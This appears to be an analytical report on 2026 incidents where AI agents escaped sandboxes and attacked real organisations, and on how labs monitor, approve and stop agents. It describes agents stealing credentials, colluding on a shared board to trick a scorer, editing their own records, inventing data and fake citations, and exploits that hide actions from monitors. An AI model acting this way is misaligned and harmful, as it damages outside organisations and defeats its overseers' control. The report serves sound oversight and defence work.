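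Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. By then the agents had run code on 41 units of Hugging Face's dataset service, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They had gone from running code in one place to administrator control in under 13 hours, so a security team that checked its alerts the next morning would have been too late.

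OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to the tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Training had also encouraged misbehaviour. OpenAI found cases in which a model was rewarded after probing systems outside its task or copying a hidden answer, and in one training run the probing became more frequent over time.

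### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate from one another. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

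OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain solutions to their tasks, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting a cheat. If the investigators are right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason to attack it. The investigators also found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part anyway because they thought it would help the other agents.

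After the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the agents then active on the board joined it. If a company runs many agents at once, one agent's bad idea can reach all the others if they share any place to write. Nobody had designed this server for conversation, and agents could communicate the same way through a free-text notes field in a shared order database.

The investigation has limits, most of which the investigators acknowledge. OpenAI chose the period they examined, could remove non-public information, and did not give them access to the main attacking model. There was so much material that they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records. The investigators found such changes in about 7 per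 cent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests.

Above all, they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned remedies. They provide good evidence of what the agents did, but only weak evidence on whether OpenAI could now stop them. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this claim still has no independent confirmation.

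### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

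An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. In each one, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database of several hundred real records. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then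 concluded that the target was real and stopped.

None of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the incidents. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that the earliest of the three had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. That is a fair reading of the dates, since Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

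In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation and described two faults in the models: they read evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and they were reckless. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. The researchers also reran the research model that had stopped on its own, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

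The September account also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which is much more serious for the affected company than a stranger reading its database. Early incident reports are valuable because they're fast, but a deployer should expect both the reported cause and the reported damage to change.

### Dozens of organisations, then more than a hundred

OpenAI kept finding cases in its own searches through the autumn. Some cases became public because outsiders found them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German-language programming wiki since mid-May. OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks. It said it had considered them similar to behaviour it had already described, and promised a standard for deciding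 what to disclose.

The first six reports under that standard appeared in mid-September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists two cases in which the task had nothing to do with hacking. In one, a model looking up earnings figures for a Californian county used an exposed access key without permission. When that failed, it invented the figures and presented them as coming from the requested source. In the other, a model had the right answer to a question about lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

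On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to public and private files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. The second delay was OpenAI's choice, since it already knew about the access. Australian officials said the agent had not obtained anyone's personal data.

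On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several US government websites, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. The data was public, but agents republished some of it elsewhere. The disclosure also covered at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it somewhere else, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which cites the BBC. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI accepted that this did not justify what the agents had done.

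The training run of 20 September shows how OpenAI's response had changed since July. An agent trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues reached a public chatbot despite the limits on its network access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were. In some, the software or staff reading the alerts had assumed that an agent never got past its network limits because it hadn't found what it was looking for.

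In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The November case did no damage. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model, during training, to write a document on health and fitness priorities. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, explains that the system summarized the earlier conversation partway through to save space. The agent then began looking for a script that nobody had mentioned, and wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an outside address. It continued even after seeing its real task again. OpenAI says that nobody's email was affected because the scripts never ran. A German headline, *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht,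 Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026), nonetheless describes the agent as trying to forward emails. Writing such a script is a warning sign, but a company counting its losses should not count it as if the emails had been sent.

### What recurs

| Incident | Setting | Control that failed | Who noticed, and when | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running OpenAI model | Limited use inside the company | Sandbox, and an instruction to post only on Slack | OpenAI, during monitored use | A private result became public |
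| Hugging Face | Hacking test with filters off | Network isolation around a shared server | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the link nine days after the break-in began | Stolen credentials, data and source code |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Hacking tests with filters off | Isolation that nobody had checked | Anthropic, after up to seven months | Stolen credentials, copied and deleted records, malicious code on 15 systems |
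| Medicare portal | Search for spending figures | Nothing kept the agent out of private files | OpenAI, after 54 days | Access to private files; no personal data, according to officials |
| 20 September | Training | Network limits | OpenAI's monitoring, after 15 minutes; stopped after two and a half hours | Unauthorised contact with an outside service |
| Email scripts | Training | The agent lost track of its task | OpenAI | None |

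With the long-running model and in Anthropic's tests, people relied at least partly on telling the model about a limit when they needed a reliable technical barrier. "Post only on Slack" was an instruction, and the long-running model found another that conflicted with it. "You have no internet access" was worse because it was false and gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fictional parts of the test. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase such limits as instructions and to check the connection before every test. A company that tells its agent "you cannot see payroll data" should likewise make sure that this is true.

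Shared access made single mistakes more damaging. A shared credential for OpenAI's package server let agents in separate sandboxes communicate and pass around stolen credentials. Removing the shared credential in July didn't stop them, because they had already learned to look for other ways to communicate. The support team's login at the refund desk has the same weakness, since it is also shared.

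The incidents also repeatedly involved impossible tasks. Agents looked for workarounds when a file was missing, a target was unreachable or a puzzle had no solution. Many companies would count an agent that gives up on such a task as a failure, and OpenAI trained for persistence because it is useful.

Detection was slow almost everywhere, but for different reasons. People at Anthropic had not looked at the records, while people at OpenAI had looked more than once and decided to carry on. More monitoring helps with the first problem but does little for the second.

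### The remedies and the evidence for them

OpenAI shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and, as Nolan reports, paused some training for two weeks, while Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would not resume training the model involved. These pauses, like the delay to GPT-6.1, slowed the companies down. But they can't show that the repairs work, because an agent has no chance to escape while it isn't running.

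OpenAI's August plan includes separate layers of network control, isolation in virtual machines and wider monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Under the plan, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The September run is the closest the plan has come to a public trial. Detection took minutes, when it had once taken weeks. But an agent still got out, and stopping the run took about five times as long as the plan allows for a serious alert, if this alert counted as one. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent that kind of escape, and reviewed its procedures for stopping a run.

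Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added software that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. Some of the other measures in the document, such as reassigning about 150 engineers to security and related work, date from April, so they were not a response to the July findings, and they did not cover the test environments.

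Anthropic did publish a check of its new monitors against its own incidents, which is more informative than a list of changes:

| Safeguard | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| New software that blocks actions as they happen | Catches the behaviour reliably, according to Anthropic |
| Hacking filters from Claude Fable 5, a released model | Would have blocked all three |
| Automatic approval mode, as in Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
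| New monitors that read the agent's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The miss in the last row is the most useful result because it shows that a monitor reading an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. Mythos 5 wrongly described its surroundings as simulated, and its account was so persuasive that the monitor accepted it and found no real harm.

The check also has a weakness, since Anthropic built the monitors after studying these same cases. A better test would use incidents the designers had never seen. METR could run such a test if its agreement with Anthropic allows it. Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

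Newer models have improved too, though not enough to make the barriers unnecessary. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic cautions that the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

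### Whether the labs can contain their agents

A pessimist could reasonably conclude from these incidents that the labs can't contain their own agents. OpenAI lost control of its package server in May, repaired it in July and lost it again within days, and another agent escaped in September. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers. If wealthy companies with expert security staff fail, the pessimist would say, an ordinary retailer has no chance.

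Anthropic's agents had no barrier to defeat. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests that ran inside its own sandbox software, it found misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through to an outside system. At OpenAI, the known failures include ordinary lapses that companies know how to avoid: a credential that many sandboxes shared, an alert that didn't lead to a stop, and tests that restarted too early.

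But OpenAI's agents also found flaws in the package server that its maker hadn't known about, and careful configuration alone can't prevent that. So the labs have shown neither that containment is impossible nor that they have achieved it for their strongest models. Companies that deploy agents can often restrict them more tightly. OpenAI needs to let agents attempt difficult hacking to measure it, whereas a shop can give a refund agent just three tools, with no general command line and no internet access.

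### Research runs and customer products

OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that customers get safeguards that these agents lacked. OpenAI has some evidence that these safeguards help. After the attack, it built a test of how often a model would compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that customers use could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tried. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

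This argument works well for the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents, which all arose from instructions to hack something. It works less well for the agents doing office tasks, one of which was looking for figures on medicines while the other uploaded a file about lakes. The long-running model was doing research for OpenAI's own staff, which is much closer to customer use than a hacking test is. The 53 images came from ChatGPT users, so a research run can affect customers even if the product works perfectly.

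Anthropic's automatic approval mode would have missed one of the company's three main incidents. The safeguards also depend on the deployer, since customers can turn such modes off. A company that connects a lab's model to its own harness through an API may not use them at all, in which case it gets the same model with whatever checks it has built itself.

Given the setting of these incidents, deployers have good reason not to expect a refund agent to attack another company. But how the incidents began still matters to them. An agent met an obstacle, had more access than its task required, and continued until someone intervened.

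### Why the cases give no failure rate

Anthropic's figures include six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total covers all runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and nobody has published how many did. The rate among runs with an open connection must be at least as high, and perhaps far higher. The search also missed some relevant records, including those of the January incident.

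Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Including the January incident, there are seven known harmful runs, or about one per 69 million transcripts. This rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the earlier one, even though the list of incidents has grown by one. Most of the added transcripts come from other kinds of work, and some cover only part of a larger task, so the lower rate mainly reflects how many records Anthropic keeps.

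The Hugging Face numbers are also hard to use. About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but they were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. Neither figure predicts what the next agent will do by itself, because each recruit made further recruits more likely, and for some purposes the whole attack counts as a single event.

The number of harmful runs is also uncertain. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has notified more than a hundred organisations and expects to spend months searching the rest of about 50 petabytes of data. The count could fall if some of those organisations decide that nothing improper happened, and it could be too low if OpenAI's search misses intrusions that the affected organisations never noticed either. A lab that searches hard will report more incidents than one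 that doesn't, so the number of disclosures is a bad way to rank companies.

A single case can still settle some questions. If a lab claims that agents in its sandbox can't reach the internet, one escape proves the claim false, however many runs had no escape. A case can also show which barrier failed, how long people took to notice and whether they then stopped the agent. In August the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The later disclosures add to the evidence that the risk is real, but they do less to establish an industry pattern, because nearly all of the detail still comes from two labs.

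To show how often these incidents happen, a lab would have to publish how many runs it made under each set of controls and how many of those it searched. It would also have to plant staged violations in the records and report how many the search found. OpenAI could do this when it finishes its review.

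## How well monitoring, human approval and stopping work in operation

When an agent got past OpenAI's network limits in September, monitoring software flagged it within minutes, but the run went on for hours. Noticing a problem, deciding what to do and halting the agent are separate tasks, and a company can do one well and another badly. The labs and outside researchers have published some figures on how these tasks go in practice, but most measure how widely people use a control, and few measure how often it catches anything.

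### How much agent traffic a monitor could check

On 21 July, the day after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee began examining the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks of unusually deep access. They could read the company's internal code and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable it.

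CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have monitored less than that, because a monitor can break down or an agent can interfere with it.

The researchers found an exploit that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its recent actions from monitoring, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They also found that Codex agents could, in principle, bypass their safety restrictions and take any action open to the person running them. A refund agent with a similar flaw would have the same powers as the employee who started it. The researchers examined what agents could do, so their findings aren't evidence that any agent had used these flaws.

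OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the patches. The researchers also assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's monitoring today, but much better evidence about its monitoring in the weeks when its agents were attacking another company.

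Under the terms of access, outsiders can't tell whether the public summary of the exercise leaves out anything important. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. In some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could disclose what a company had removed, but here they couldn't do so independently.

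OpenAI has agreed to more openness about the limits of its next outside check. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced in November that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, and that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect such attempts.

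### What gaps in coverage do to a detection rate

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's monitor flagged 90 per cent of the unsanctioned actions in the traffic it covered. It would then catch about 68 per cent of all unsanctioned actions at the low end of METR's range for coverage (0.75 × 0.90) and about 85 per cent at the high end (0.94 × 0.90). Out of 100 unsanctioned actions, 15 to 32 would go unnoticed, and possibly more, since OpenAI may not have monitored everything that was eligible.

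Extending the monitor to all traffic would help more than improving its accuracy. If it covers 75 per cent of traffic, raising its detection rate on that traffic from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the overall detection rate from 68 to 74 per cent. Extending the original monitor to all traffic would raise the overall rate to 90 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that agents misbehave equally often in covered and uncovered traffic, which is doubtful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran in the less closely monitored research systems. If half of all unsanctioned actions happened in uncovered traffic, the same monitor would catch only 45 per cent of them. A shop would have this problem if it monitored its refund agent but not the sub-agents it starts.

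### What OpenAI's newer monitors read

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not applied it to all training and other work with tools. In the newer system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or fragment of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

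OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Since August, it has required the system whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning. Astra, then unreleased, had to be monitored whenever it used tools. These rules should close much of the gap that METR found, but METR's estimate doesn't cover them, so someone outside OpenAI still needs to check their effect on coverage.

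The investigators examine a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI says these notes help it catch misbehaviour it might miss by checking only actions and final answers, and may also help it understand a model's goals. The notes showed why OpenAI's long-running model had disguised an action, but they can also mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did. Examining them also becomes less useful if newer models write down less of their reasoning or express it less clearly.

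Labs rely heavily on software to monitor their own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now's newsletter article on METR's findings. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions.

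### What people do when an agent asks for approval

Customers' habits are better documented. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

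Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that as people get to know an agent, they stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but users mostly interrupt for mundane reasons. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the user wanted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users already had what they needed. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how well people catch unsanctioned actions, and it can't show how many they let through.

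Agents also sometimes run for longer than most people will watch closely. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

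Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help, rather than out of neglect.

For agents that customers had built themselves, Anthropic examined 998,481 separate tool calls.

| What Anthropic estimated | Share of tool calls |
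|---|---|
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| A person was involved, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person was involved, on highly complex tasks | 67% |
| The action appeared to be irreversible | 0.8% |

The 73 per cent includes any kind of human involvement, not just actions that a person approved. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering and only a few per cent from customer service, so the averages may not apply to a refund desk.

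People were less often involved in complex work, where they might be most useful. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Irreversible actions made up a small share of the sample, but still amounted to about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which a refund agent might send after every case.

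Claude sometimes stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, so a deployer can't rely on it to ask for approval before making a risky payment.

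### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of what the agent asks to do, according to *the human in the loop illusion* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. A high approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent and someone who always clicks "yes" approves 100 per cent. To check whether its staff are paying attention, a company could plant dummy payment requests that a careful person would refuse and count how many they approve.

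Code review provides more direct evidence of fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, in 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they asked for changes less often. The effort they put into comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which the study attributes to changes waiting in a growing queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them.

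Habituation is a fairly convincing explanation for the shift in approval rates. The study found that the shift followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and that the median size of a change stayed the same. In the same projects, approval rates for changes written by people fell over the same period. These findings make it less likely that the agents had simply improved or that their changes had become easier to review. But some reviewers may have learned which of an agent's changes they could safely approve. A count of the faults they missed would be better evidence than approval rates.

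Approving an agent's live actions also differs from reviewing its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that these actions may have effects that never appear in the code the agent produces. An agent could send the shop's customer list to a stranger while fixing the refund bug, and the finished code would show no sign of it. The study adds that researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully are equally careful when approving an agent's actions. So the evidence on habituation applies to approvals mainly by analogy, though the analogy seems strong for an employee who sees dozens of similar refund requests a day, nearly all legitimate.

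Software can take over some of these decisions. Willison thinks Claude Code's automatic approval mode is better than making people click "OK" every few steps, because he sees confirmation fatigue as a real problem. He notes that the mode still wouldn't have prevented the action in 11 per cent of cases. People would probably read requests more carefully if they saw fewer of them, which would be a good reason to save human approval for large or irreversible actions. Neither the usage data nor the code review study tested whether they would.

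### A stop within 35 seconds

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for halting models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run, Control Room gives it an identification number, which the job must send with every request to a model. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone has stopped the job, the software refuses all its requests, while other jobs carry on.

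*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because the company uses only a few kinds of it, while researchers constantly change the code for their own experiments. This is a sensible place for a stop mechanism because a bug in an experiment can't prevent the stop, and an agent that rewrites the experiment's code still can't get an answer from the model without permission.

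The 35 seconds is a maximum. To cope with the volume of requests, the system briefly stores permissions it has already given, so a job can keep using one for a short time after the order to stop. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's explanation of this delay, which the company hopes to eliminate. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request from research jobs until Control Room recovers. That is safer than letting jobs continue unchecked, but one fault could halt OpenAI's research.

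When a case is serious enough, OpenAI's monitoring model can stop a job without waiting for a person, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA*, a French news article. OpenAI also continuously searches its systems for models that someone has started outside Control Room, whether by mistake or on purpose.

Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's process may keep running, although it can't get any more output from the model. A script the agent had already written and launched might therefore continue. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un „buton de oprire de urgență” pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian article, points out that a stop also doesn't guarantee that anyone can undo earlier actions. If an agent has sent $8,000 to the wrong person,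 for example, someone still has to get the money back.

OpenAI's 35-second claim is specific enough to test, but Clubic reports that no independent body has published a check of it. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether staff use the system when they should. A faster switch wouldn't have helped in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym test didn't have to stop.

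### Where the time goes

Suppose an agent takes one action every 10 seconds, and a monitor needs 30 minutes to detect a problem and immediately orders a stop, which takes another 35 seconds. The agent can take about 183 actions before it stops. Making the stop instant would prevent only three, whereas detecting the problem in 15 minutes would prevent 90.

Often a person also has to decide whether the alert is real. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm in the most serious cases. With an agent that acts every 10 seconds, the whole process could look like this:

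| Stage | Time allowed | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system issues an alert | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Staff decide whether the alert is false | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Control Room stops the model's output | 35 seconds | 3 |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 363 |

The total could be higher, because the 30 minutes for an alert start only after the monitoring system flags the activity. It could be much lower if staff recognise the problem at once or the monitor stops the job automatically.

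In the September escape, most of the delay came after the alert. At one action every 10 seconds, the agent could have taken about 90 actions in the 15 minutes before the alert and about 800 more before the run ended. Control Room would have prevented most of those later actions if staff had quickly decided to stop the run but struggled to do so, but it would have made little difference if they had spent the time deciding.

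The cost of a delay depends on what each action can do. If the agent in the first example issued a $100 refund with every action, the shop would lose $18,300 before the stop took effect. If the payment system capped the agent's refunds at $1,000 a day, the shop would lose at most $1,000 that day, no matter how long it took anyone to notice.

### What customers can use and what only the lab can use

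OpenAI's detectors need access to a model's internal activity, which customers don't get when they use a model through a lab's service. Customers can see only as much of a model's written reasoning as the lab chooses to show. METR could read raw chains of thought for its risk report because the four companies agreed to provide them. Control Room is for OpenAI's research. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it offers to customers, but withdrawing a whole model to stop one shop's refund agent would be drastic.

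| Measure | What the lab can do | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring internal activity | Inspect the model as it produces each token | Nothing, with a model it uses through the lab's service |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Read all of it | Read whatever the lab makes available |
| Monitoring actions | Examine requests that pass through its service | Keep full records of the agent's actions in its own systems |
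| Approval | Build approval settings into its products | Choose the settings and supply the people |
| Stopping | Refuse to run the model | Halt its own harness, or revoke the agent's credentials |

Customers can also buy stopping tools from other companies, since The Indian Express reports that Microsoft, CrowdStrike and others have developed kill switches. Customers can test any method on their own agents and time how long the agent takes to stop.

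In some ways the customer can see more than the lab. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. It also can't tell whether a trade that Claude orders takes place, or whether a person reviews the result later. If an agent issued three $90 refunds to get around a $100 cap, Anthropic might see three unrelated requests, each within the limit. The shop could see from its payment records that all three were for the same order.

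## What official guidance asks of companies that deploy agents

In 2026 governments began to advise companies on using agents safely. The most direct advice for deployers is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The centre wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

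On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA added ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) says the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though deployers can use them too. The article calls this the first government effort of its kind, but the advice from May came five months earlier.

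*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a companion report on agentic risk management. The report sets out ten principles, drawing on input from AI developers and on existing rules and standards.

### Choosing the task

In their May guidance, the six agencies say companies should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should first ask whether they need an agent at all. For example, a shop might find that ordinary software can refund every jacket the warehouse has scanned as returned, leaving only the disputed cases.

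The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they suggest classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Looking up an order is clearly low-risk, unlike exporting the customer list. An $80 refund to the original card is harder to classify, because one mistaken refund costs little but a thousand would cost $80,000.

The risk also depends on what the agent is connected to. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives an agent the seemingly harmless job of sorting customer support tickets. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

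The guidance also includes advice on high-impact actions, which companies wouldn't need if their agents did only low-risk work. The most sensible reading is that a low-risk task can include an occasional risky step, and that the agent must stop before taking it. Even on this reading, it's unclear whether a shop's agent should issue refunds.

### Limiting access at every step

In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that an attacker tricks into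 using authority the attacker lacks.

The agencies recommend checking permission at each request and using credentials that expire when the job ends. At the refund desk, the payment system would confirm that a return is still open before each refund, rather than rely on a check made when the agent started that morning. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own permissions.

In a third scenario, an insider tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permission to write files also covers the logs. The agencies recommend running agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

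The agencies advise companies to keep a list of approved outside tools and versions, and to describe each tool in plain language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker could therefore make agents more likely to choose a malicious tool by describing it persuasively.

### Dividing the work

The companion report divides the work on each of its ten principles among the companies involved. The table shortens its advice.

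| Principle | What it means | The deployer's part | The part of developers and cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can do only what its current task needs | Set the limits and require fresh authorisation to go beyond them | Build access checks and isolated environments |
| Traceable identity | Records show which agent acted, and for whom | Manage the agent's credentials throughout their life | Build ways to verify the agent and report changes to the model |
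| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did | Protect the logs and set alerts | Build the logging |
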